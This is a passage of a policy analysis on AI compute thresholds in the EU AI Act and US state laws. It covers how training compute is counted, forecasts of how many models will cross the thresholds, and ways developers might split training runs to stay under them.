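The link from capability to harm is even less direct. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with the birth weight below which doctors treat a baby as at risk, a measure with a direct and well-documented relation to harm. An AI model's risk also depends on what was in its training data, how people use it and how much work its developers did to make it safe. Two models with equal test scores can pose quite different risks if one runs behind a company's filters and anyone can download the other.

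Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. The Transformer essay says thresholds don't help against non-consensual sexual imagery or racial bias, which small models can also produce. It defends thresholds for "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models don't yet have but may soon develop, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. Such an ability is most likely to appear first in the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler also accept that some models with little training compute are dangerous, and expect other kinds of regulation to deal with some of them.

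Cohere also objected in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, and that regulators would therefore overlook present risks. This seems to have been right about the 10^26 threshold but wrong about the EU's threshold of 10^25, which GPT-4 had passed in 2023 by Epoch AI's estimate.

An ability can also become more or less dangerous while the model stays the same. Erben and colleagues give the example of a risk that shrinks because other AI systems help defend against it, or because society has had time to adapt. Epoch AI finds that the leading models' abilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A threshold that catches only the leading models therefore gives regulators some warning, probably months, before much smaller models can do the same things.

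### The case for a rough filter

Heim and Koessler, responding to Hooker, accept that she raises relevant challenges but think she misjudges what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. They propose compute only as a first filter, so the developer of a harmless model that is wrongly included faces little more than some tests and paperwork.

Critics would rather measure a model's dangerous abilities directly. The Transformer essay adds that, without compute as a filter, somebody would have to do this for every new model, which would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that obviously pose no such risk. Large companies could afford this, but many start-ups couldn't. The number of users or a model's demonstrated impact would make a worse filter, because nobody can measure either until after release.

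This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish thresholds. It works less well for a model like GPT-5, because a filter that misses one of the best models of its year fails to do the one thing its defenders want it for. Transformer's essay, written when the first reasoning models were appearing, anticipated this problem and suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model. It also pointed to versions of SB 1047 that covered models as capable as those above the threshold, an option it calls "a bit of a fudge". That option would also require someone to test models below the threshold, which the filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

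The protection for start-ups also depends on the threshold slowly rising, as the essay assumes it will. If the threshold stays fixed while chips get cheaper, companies with less and less money will cross it.

### Raising or lowering the number

Regulators updating a threshold have good reasons to move it in either direction. They might lower it because algorithms are becoming more efficient. If 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP will soon be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP now, a regulator who was worried about that level of capability should lower the threshold to match. They might raise it because their staff and money are limited, since more models cross a fixed threshold every year and someone has to assess each one. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold should go up if the models above it prove fairly harmless. More malicious users, or weaker institutions to deal with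 the consequences, would be a reason to lower it.

The two main arguments soon lead to very different thresholds. Suppose again that efficiency triples and the largest training runs grow 4.4-fold each year. After two years, a regulator who started at 10^26 would have to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 to keep capturing today's level of capability. To stay equally close to the largest runs, the regulator would have to raise it to 1.9 × 10^27, which is more than 170 times higher than the first figure.

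Better measurements would not settle this, because the two regulators want different things. Erben and colleagues ask policymakers whether they aim to examine each new level of capability when it first appears or to cover every model that has reached a given level. The threshold should rise with the largest models under the first aim and fall under the second, in which case the regulator should prepare for a very long list of models.

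Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed a compute threshold if it stays fixed. They expect the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and they assign 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide that training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 per cent of training compute.

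The share that goes to the largest model matters a good deal, because a small share leaves enough for many others of similar size. Kumar and Manning let this share vary between 5 and 50 per cent and ran the forecast 1,000 times. The table gives the medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
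|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Each year, more new models pass each fixed compute threshold than the year before. In 2028, about 48 would pass 10^25 FLOP.

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within their 90 per cent ranges, although some of those ranges were wide. Epoch AI extrapolated its own data and got a similar result, with around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Erben and colleagues' forecasts are much less certain, running from 25 to about 2,000 models for 10^25 across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

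The forecast has biases in both directions. Its data cover only notable models, so it misses some models, especially those well below the largest. It also leaves out companies that modify other developers' models and may have duties of their own. But it counts models that are available only outside the EU, and video generators, which the AI Act may not treat as general-purpose. The pattern it extrapolates ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. If other developers follow OpenAI's approach with GPT-5 and focus on post-training smaller models, fewer models will cross 10^26 than Kumar and Manning expect.

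### Relative thresholds

The last column of the table varies much less than the others. It is based on a relative threshold, which Kumar and Manning call "frontier-connected". The rule would cover any model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They suggest that a regulator could identify the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and apply the rule to every model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. The median stays between 14 and 16 new models a year. If the cutoff is about a third instead of a tenth, the median is 6 to 8.

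In mid-2025, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A relative threshold set at a tenth of that would have been 4.6 × 10^25. It would have covered GPT-5, a leading model trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that laws with a 10^26 threshold do not cover. It would also have excluded GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, two older models that the EU's presumption covers. After another year of 4.4-fold growth in the largest run, the threshold would have risen to 2 × 10^26, and a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-5 would have fallen below it.

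A relative threshold adjusts to the size of training runs, but it doesn't change when a new method lets a small run match a large one. Erben and colleagues regard this as the most serious drawback. They also mention that developers would find it harder to plan without knowing the threshold in advance, and that a leading company might time or slant its disclosures to move it. One enormous run would raise the threshold for everyone and exempt models that had become no safer. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the overall trend among the leading models, which would make it less sensitive to any single run. Either way, the regulator needs reliable figures for the largest runs, and at present it would often have only estimates.

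Kumar and Manning raise the more basic question of whether risk depends on a model's absolute compute or on how far it is behind the largest model's. A model that could help someone build a weapon can still do so after a rival trains a bigger one. This may be acceptable to a regulator that mainly wants early warning.

Erben and colleagues prefer a fixed threshold that regulators review often. They advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the authority to review the threshold twice a year with technical experts, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and what is known about efficiency. At the growth rates they assume, a threshold that has to last six months should allow for training runs doubling in size. Since a run typically takes two to six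 months, they also want regulators to publish the range they expect for future thresholds, so that a change doesn't surprise developers partway through a run.

The study's conclusions are less settled than its summary suggests. The implementation chapter leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, because reviews at fixed intervals can lag behind events and let companies time their releases around them. According to the study, thresholds would also be undermined if efficiency started to improve faster than compute grows, or if developers stopped enlarging their base models and instead improved them with post-training that uses little compute. The study found no sign of the second development, but GPT-5, which was released after the experts had finished their work, looks like at least a partial example of it.

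Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would match the one used by South Korea and the American states. It would also end the presumption for models like GPT-5, although the Commission could still designate them individually. If the aim is to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as the study recommends, the Commission would probably have to raise the threshold again within a year or two. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 17 new models will pass 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028.

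## What counts towards a model's training compute

Neither the AI Act nor the American state laws explain in detail how to calculate a model's training compute. The fullest official explanation is in the annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Erben and colleagues propose somewhat different rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count far more compute than either.

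### Measuring from the hardware and from the design

The hardware-based method works from the chips:

C = n × t × p × u

Here n is the number of chips, t is the time they ran in seconds, p is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The design-based method calculates compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

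Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, equivalent to running 16,384 of them for 78 days. That is 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit numbers Meta used. Utilisation was between 38 and 43 per cent, depending on the stage of training. At 41 per cent, the result is:

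(1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.41 = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 19 per cent higher than the first figure. Part of the gap comes from the computation used to compare each token with the others in the input, which 6ND leaves out. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, this increases the total by a fraction of roughly L/(12W), where L is the input length in tokens and W is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so the increase is about 4 per cent for inputs of 8,192 tokens and 67 per cent for inputs of 131,072. Erben and colleagues report that only about 5 per cent of the model's training used the very long inputs, and put the more detailed total at 4.06 × 10^25.

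The rest of the gap is probably idle time. Meta measured utilisation while the model was training, but the recorded hours may well include restarts after hardware failures. If the chips were idle for a tenth of the time, the two results would agree almost exactly. The results aren't fully independent, though, because NVIDIA's formula for utilisation starts from the number of operations the model's design requires. An estimate that uses a published utilisation figure therefore relies partly on the design-based count.

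Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both figures and compare their average with the threshold. Their main text uses the geometric mean, but their annex uses the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above the EU's threshold and the harmonic mean is just below it.

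The Commission lets providers choose their method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions. A run honestly estimated at 8 × 10^24 could therefore have taken 1.04 × 10^25.

If regulators had to choose one method, Erben and colleagues would mostly prefer the hardware-based one, because it works for any training technique and reveals little about the model's design. But it can't separate operations that count from those that don't when both run on the same chips, and it doesn't cover computation on another company's servers.

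### Adjusting the 6ND formula

The largest correction is for mixture-of-experts models, where only the parameters used for each token count. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the compute of several open models, including Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold.

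Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. The Commission offers 6ND only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so N counts them all. For other models, a provider multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which also leaves out the unused experts.

The count also needs correcting when a developer freezes part of a model and trains the rest. A frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, because the developer doesn't compute an update for it.

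The guidelines seem to contain a mistake about long inputs. Kaplan and colleagues treat the extra computation for long inputs as small if the model's width is well above a twelfth of the input length. The Commission's test instead compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the input length. A model with a billion parameters would pass with an input of several billion tokens, so a provider can never use the test to detect that 6ND is too low.

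### Three general rules

The Commission uses two totals. For the 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which under recital 111 of the Act covers all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation. The guidelines state a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and list exceptions, which the Commission may change as technology develops.

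Erben and colleagues call their rule "inclusionary by default" because computation that contributes directly to parameter updates counts unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. In doubtful cases, the developer counts computation if it either updates the parameters itself or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

Erben and colleagues illustrate the second question with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the resulting move took only about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training updates would therefore leave out more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the games were tailored to the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training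 a different program.

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses in developing the finished system, even if it wasn't strictly necessary. They would exempt resources that others have made freely available, and work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society. Developers would have to justify each exemption and estimate in an itemised report that others can audit.

The table shows whether each kind of computation counts towards the total. "Implied" means the source doesn't name the case, but the answer follows from a general rule.

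| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts generated in reinforcement learning | Yes (implied) | Yes | Yes (implied) |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | No, if other models could use it | Yes (implied) |
| Public synthetic data | No | No | No, but the developer's own recent releases may count |
| Failed and exploratory runs | No | No | Yes, with grey areas for basic research |
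| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | No | Yes |
| Training a reward model | No | No, unless the two models train each other | Yes (implied) |
| Models merged by averaging | Yes, all of them | Yes, with shared training counted once | Yes (implied) |
| Existing models joined into a mixture of experts | Yes, all of them | Only the largest | Yes (implied) |
| Recomputation to save memory | No | Not addressed | Yes |
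| Safety evaluations | No | No (implied) | No |
| Safety fine-tuning | Yes (implied) | Yes | No, if it adds no capability |

Researchers disagree about the last row. Casper and colleagues don't want a threshold to discourage developers from making models safer. Erben and colleagues reply that safety training often improves a model's abilities too, so an exemption would be hard to apply.

### Generated attempts and synthetic data

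Reinforcement learning for language models resembles AlphaGo Zero's training. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the weights to favour the better ones. For a model with N parameters, writing a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N. If the developer trains on every attempt, writing them adds a third to the compute used for training. If it trains on only one in ten, writing takes 20N operations for every 6N of training, more than three-quarters of the total.

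The Commission's annex doesn't mention these attempts, but they clearly contribute to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues explicitly count them, but say they can't yet give definitive guidance on training for reasoning because companies other than DeepSeek have disclosed very little about their methods.

The Commission counts the operations used to generate synthetic data before training, unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. Erben and colleagues, by contrast, leave out the operations used to generate data that could also be used to train other models.

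Suppose a developer pre-trains a 100-billion-parameter model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It then uses a private 400-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens, and trains the first model on the best one trillion. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on the selected ones takes 6 × 10^23. The total is 1.36 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule and 5.6 × 10^24 under the study's, so the model exceeds the threshold only under the Commission's rule.

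Erben and colleagues leave these data out for practical reasons. Auditors can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. UltraFeedback, a dataset used to teach models which answers are better, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that don't publish their compute. Erben and colleagues also don't want to treat a company that generates its own data worse than one that buys data. These are good reasons for excluding data from elsewhere, but they are weaker when a developer runs the generating model itself and can count the tokens. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that Recital 111 also names synthetic data generation, so the Commission could hardly have ignored it.

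A developer could exploit the exception for public data by publishing its own synthetic data and no longer counting the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues raise this problem for open resources in general. They suggest that regulators might still count resources the developer released shortly before the project began, for example in the previous six months. The Commission's guidelines have no such rule for synthetic data.

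### Experiments, teachers and reward models

The Commission excludes research that improves a model only through what people learn from it, and Erben and colleagues similarly leave out abandoned runs. Casper and colleagues object that developers could use this exclusion to hide large parts of their work from oversight.

Counting every experiment would fit badly with the current thresholds. If final training made up 4 per cent of the compute in a large developer's project, roughly the share for Moshi, a project with a final run of only 4 × 10^23 FLOP would use 10^25 FLOP in total. Lawmakers could raise the thresholds to compensate, but two identical models would still have different totals if one company had needed more attempts to develop its model.

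The Commission is not entirely consistent about what counts. It counts the compute used for discarded samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones. The same reasoning would count all five versions of a model when a developer trains five and releases the best, but the Commission doesn't say how to treat that case.

Casper and colleagues consider distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", the most important gap. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train it. The Commission's draft guidelines, which they used for comparison, counted the teacher's training. The final guidelines exclude that training but count the operations a teacher uses to generate private training data.

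Reward models learn to predict which answers people prefer. They raise a similar question on a smaller scale, and the Commission excludes the compute used to train them. Erben and colleagues examine a related method that the Allen Institute for AI used for Tülu 405B. The developer collects answers from several models, has another model grade them, and trains its model on pairs of better and worse answers.

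Under the study's rule, the answers and grades don't count, because other developers could reuse them. The training itself does, as does a pass through an unchanged copy of the model for comparison. Together these take eight operations per parameter for each token:

8 × (150 × 10^6) × (405 × 10^9) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 80,000 times less than the compute used to train the original model, yet it raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Tracking such small amounts would barely help a regulator judge whether a model is near a threshold. Erben and colleagues would therefore let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. The regulator could still ask about a particular technique if it suspected that the technique had added a dangerous ability using little compute.

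### Combined models

Developers can merge models by averaging their parameters. Erben and colleagues would add up the compute used to train all the merged models but count any shared training once. If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three copies, trains each with another 10^24 FLOP and averages them, the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the base three times would give 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also includes the compute used to train all the combined weights. It doesn't mention shared training, but counting it once seems the natural reading.

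The Commission and Erben and colleagues differ on mixture-of-experts models built from existing ones. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, which gives 10^25. They argue that such a model may mostly reuse existing abilities. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute, and say regulators should reconsider it if that happens. The rule is hard to reconcile with their own rule for merging, and the Commission's is safer.

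The Commission treats all further development by the same provider as part of the same model, so the compute used for that development counts towards the total. If another company continues the training, the separate one-third test applies.

### Recomputation and number formats

The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a training-time formula from the paper on the Megatron-LM training software. The formula uses eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The extra two match a full repeat of the forward pass, which would raise the total by a third.

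The Commission excludes recomputation from training compute. Casper and colleagues would count it, along with every other operation the hardware carries out, even multiplication by zero. The Commission's choice seems better here because recomputation only reproduces the same numbers, and a developer with more memory could train an identical model without it.

Developers also choose how many bits to use for each number. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so the same training takes less time but about the same number of operations. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues count floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision. But a developer using the hardware-based method has to use the chip's peak speed for the precision it trained at. NVIDIA gives 1,979 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers on an H100, twice the 16-bit speed, so using the wrong speed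 could halve or double the estimate.

BitNet, a newer design that stores each parameter in about one bit, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in 6ND could fall to 0.16 for such models. A run that 6ND puts at 10^26 FLOP would then come to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The 0.16 figure looks like an error, because they derive it from the operations' energy savings rather than their number. It also conflicts with their advice to count operations equally regardless of precision.

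The American state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, but the AI Act refers only to floating-point ones, and the Commission's annex doesn't address integers. On a literal reading, a model trained largely with integer arithmetic could stay under the EU's threshold however much computation its training took.

### When a developer knows it will cross the threshold

The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins, so the two-week limit for notifying the Commission can start before training does. The provider must notify if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, and otherwise must keep monitoring the model's compute. For example, a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would cross the threshold if the provider later decided to use another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

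Waiting until a model crosses the threshold would give regulators little warning. If Meta had used 16,384 chips throughout, Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^25 FLOP within about three weeks of starting a run that took two and a half months.

Erben and colleagues describe how a company's estimate of training compute becomes more precise as training approaches. Three to twelve months before training, the company knows roughly how many chips it will have and how large the model might be. It settles the main design one to three months before, and tests it with smaller runs two to six weeks before. In the last two weeks, it fixes the settings and commits the chips. They think these last two weeks are the best time for the first notification, although their summary says three to four weeks before training. The company would send more details when training is complete, and again when the model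 is final.

The first notification would include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the planned duration, so that the authority could check the compute estimate. It would contain little information about the model's risks, since the model wouldn't exist yet. A provider contesting the classification at this stage would therefore have to rely on forecasts or comparisons with existing models.

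Notification in stages also assumes that training has a clear beginning and end, but some developers may move towards updating their models continuously. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should give notice when it commits to a training plan that it expects will cross the threshold within a set period.

### Designs that fall just outside the rules

Any precise counting rule encourages developers to choose methods it leaves out, so that they comply technically while defeating its purpose. Erben and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal and warn that "cumulative compute" could need constant reassessment as a result. A rule can also affect design choices when developers aren't trying to evade it. If merging two models doubles the counted compute without doubling the capability, a developer near the threshold has a reason to avoid merging, even if it would be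 useful.

They reply that the rules should describe what a computation does rather than list named techniques. A new method then counts from the start if it updates the model or produces training inputs tailored to that model. The authority can ask for details of anything a developer has left out, and a hardware-based estimate well above the design-based one may indicate a large omission.

This works well for new kinds of reinforcement learning but less well for the exclusions that the study itself creates. A developer could move compute into reusable synthetic data, and the hardware records would show that the chips had been busy but not whether the work should have counted. The 20 per cent allowance is also risky near a threshold. The study doesn't make clear whether developers can leave minor operations out of the total altogether. If they can, a developer could count a run of 1.2 × 10^25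 FLOP as 9.7 × 10^24 by leaving out 19 per cent.

Casper and colleagues would count almost everything, which leaves fewer gaps but would require developers to keep much fuller records and share more sensitive information with regulators. They accept that some cases would remain unclear, such as basic research that helps several models.

The Commission can revise its list of exceptions if developers start to exploit one, without an amendment to the Act. The statutes in California, New York and Illinois have no such list, so developers there have to decide for themselves whether synthetic data or a teacher model counts.

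## Splitting one training effort into several runs

Compute structuring means splitting or altering computing work so that no counted part reaches a regulatory threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare it to breaking a large financial transaction into smaller ones to avoid reporting requirements meant to prevent money laundering and tax evasion.

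A developer that splits its training may be avoiding the law or breaking it. If the rule doesn't count the total compute of the parts, the developer could describe its whole plan to the regulator and still have no duties. The usual remedy is an aggregation rule, which adds together the compute of several runs, models or companies before comparing it with the threshold. If the total already counts and the developer conceals part of the work, it is breaking the law. A better definition would then do little, because the regulator lacks evidence, such as cloud providers' records.

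Seferis and Fist describe these splits as hypothetical scenarios to prepare for. Developers have had little reason to try them so far. A company just above 10^26 FLOP has light duties in California unless its revenue is also high, and the European Commission could not impose fines until August 2026.

### Runs in sequence

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, saves the weights, and later continues training from them in two more runs of the same size. The total reaches 8 × 10^25 FLOP after the second run and 1.2 × 10^26 after the third. A limit of 10^26 FLOP per run never applies, because each run uses less than half that amount, but a cumulative limit of 10^26 applies from halfway through the third run.

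Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward way to split a run, because it changes the logistics but hardly changes the technical work. The 2023 US executive order may have allowed it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether the order's threshold included fine-tuning. If it didn't, a developer with a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could have kept training the same weights on general data and called it fine-tuning, instead of starting a larger run that it would have had to report.

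California's SB 53 adds together the compute from a single developer's training runs on a model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also treats the total as cumulative. All three runs therefore count, and the model becomes a frontier model during the third.

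The company's own duties could begin earlier, because SB 53, like New York's law, also covers a developer that has started training and intends to cross the threshold. If the company planned all three runs from the start, it was arguably a frontier developer on the first day. If it decided on the third run only after finishing the second, its duties would start much later, even though the model and compute are the same.

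Splitting can still matter once the model is above the threshold. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large frontier developers decide what counts as substantial and explain in their published frameworks how they decide. A company that sets a high bar could release a series of modest updates without having to report any of them, even if together they changed the model a great deal.

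The EU's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training, so saving the weights and starting a new run from them doesn't reset the count. The company in the example would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP a quarter of the way through its first run. If its runs were a tenth as large, it would pass the threshold during the third.

A developer might argue that releasing a model resets the compute count, because Recital 111 of the AI Act mentions only activities "prior to deployment". The company could then release its model after the second run and do the third afterwards. But the European Commission's guidelines treat the provider's later work on a model, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that later development by the original provider never creates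 a new model. The guidelines aren't binding, however, so a court could still read the recital more narrowly.

It is unclear how the lifecycle rule applies when a developer branches a model. Suppose the developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two copies, and trains one for coding and the other for speech with 3 × 10^24 each. If both branches are still the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If only the compute that contributed to a branch's own capabilities counts toward its total, which is the general rule in the annex to the guidelines, each branch has 9 × 10^24 and neither crosses the threshold. The second reading makes more sense, because neither branch benefits from all the training.

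According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models above its main threshold and any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos report that, in the final bill, the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million.

Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning wouldn't have counted if the starting model was below 10^26. On that reading, the three runs of 4 × 10^25 would have escaped regulation, because the second and third, though each larger than 3 × 10^25, start from a model that isn't covered. But the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or its derivative, so further work on an uncovered model wasn't fine-tuning, and a court might have called it ordinary training and added up all three runs. Either way, the limit of 3 × 10^25 was suited to deciding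 when someone's changes to a very large model produce a new one, and it did little about a large model that a developer builds up from smaller runs.

### Parts trained separately and joined

A developer can also split the work into parts that run at the same time. If several data centres train copies of one model and regularly exchange updates, they are carrying out a single run, because all the work goes into one set of weights. Even a per-run limit therefore applies to their combined compute. Renting the chips through several cloud accounts may make the run harder to detect, but it doesn't change how much compute counts towards the limit.

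A developer could instead train the parts independently. Seferis and Fist give the example of training each expert in a mixture-of-experts model separately, then joining them and doing some fine-tuning. They say nobody knows whether this would work at the scale of the leading models, or how efficient it would be.

Suppose a developer trains four models with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, merges them, and trains the merged model with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP, but the largest single run is less than a third of the American threshold. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the merged weights, so the full total counts in the EU.

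SB 53 is less clear because it refers to "the original training run", and here there are four. If only one of them counted, the total would be 3.2 × 10^25. But under the law, the total must "include" the original run and later modifications, which leaves room for other runs, and the basic test is whether the model "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Adding up all the parts therefore seems the more natural reading. A short amendment on combined models would remove the doubt.

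### Work divided among companies

Compute is harder to add up across successive runs or separately trained parts when different companies do the work. The law then has to specify whether the compute counts towards one total and, if it does, who has the duties.

If three companies with the same parent each carry out one of the three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the result may well be a frontier model under SB 53, since its training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started training such a model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to cross the law's threshold. None of the three companies has used more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Read literally, SB 53 seems to allow a frontier model that has no frontier developer, so nobody would have to publish a report on it.

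SB 53 counts a corporate group's revenue together but apparently not its compute. It defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a common owner with it, but uses the term only in the revenue test, which adds affiliates' income to a developer's own to decide whether the developer is a large frontier developer. A court might still treat sister companies with a common plan as a single developer, and the parent might count as having used all the compute if it directed the work. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding affiliates' compute in the same way as their revenue. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and could propose this one then. New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions, so their laws probably have the same gap.

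The EU's rules deal better with companies that work together, because the provider can be a company other than the one that did the training. Under the Commission's guidelines, if one company has another develop a model and then puts that model on the market, the first company is the provider. Training done on the provider's behalf is part of the same model's lifecycle, so a parent that releases a model built by its subsidiaries would have to count all their runs. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

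The guidelines leave hard cases to individual assessment, including fine-tuning through an API, an online connection that lets a customer request changes to a model without receiving its weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer has modified the model. Considering who controls the weights would also help when a supposedly independent partner trains a model but never gets to decide what happens to it.

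### The one-third rule

The hardest case for the EU is an independent company that downloads or licenses a finished model and trains it further for its own purposes. The Commission considers the company the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for this is that the further training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

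The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more operations for a large model than for a small one. A fixed number of FLOP would allow a company to add much more data to a small model than to a large one. The Commission also reasons that a modification this large probably involves a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and the published summary of training data. It adds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the risks. These are sensible reasons for a relative threshold, but the Commission gives no measurements to show that it should be a third. It accepts that few modifications currently reach that level.

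The one-third rule works well if unrelated companies carry out the three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The first company's model already exceeds the EU's threshold. The second company adds as much compute as the first used, and the third adds half as much as the first two combined. Both additions exceed one third, so both companies become providers. A modified version of a model with systemic risk presumably has high-impact capabilities too, so both would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks.

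The EU's one-third rule for modified models works much less well when the original model is just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company modifies it with another 2.9 × 10^24. The second company has added just under a third of the original compute, so it normally isn't the provider of the modified model. Yet the total is 1.19 × 10^25, almost a fifth above the EU's threshold. The first company didn't cross the threshold either, because the second company wasn't acting on its behalf and the added compute therefore doesn't count toward the first company's total.

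The AI Act itself might lead to a different result. Article 51 attaches the presumption to the model, whoever trained it, and the annex to the guidelines counts the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from. By that count, the modified model has passed 10^25, but no company has a clear duty to report it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis of general-purpose AI models that other companies have changed, finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specifies who is responsible below the one-third line. The firm infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the second company markets the model under its own name or trademark.

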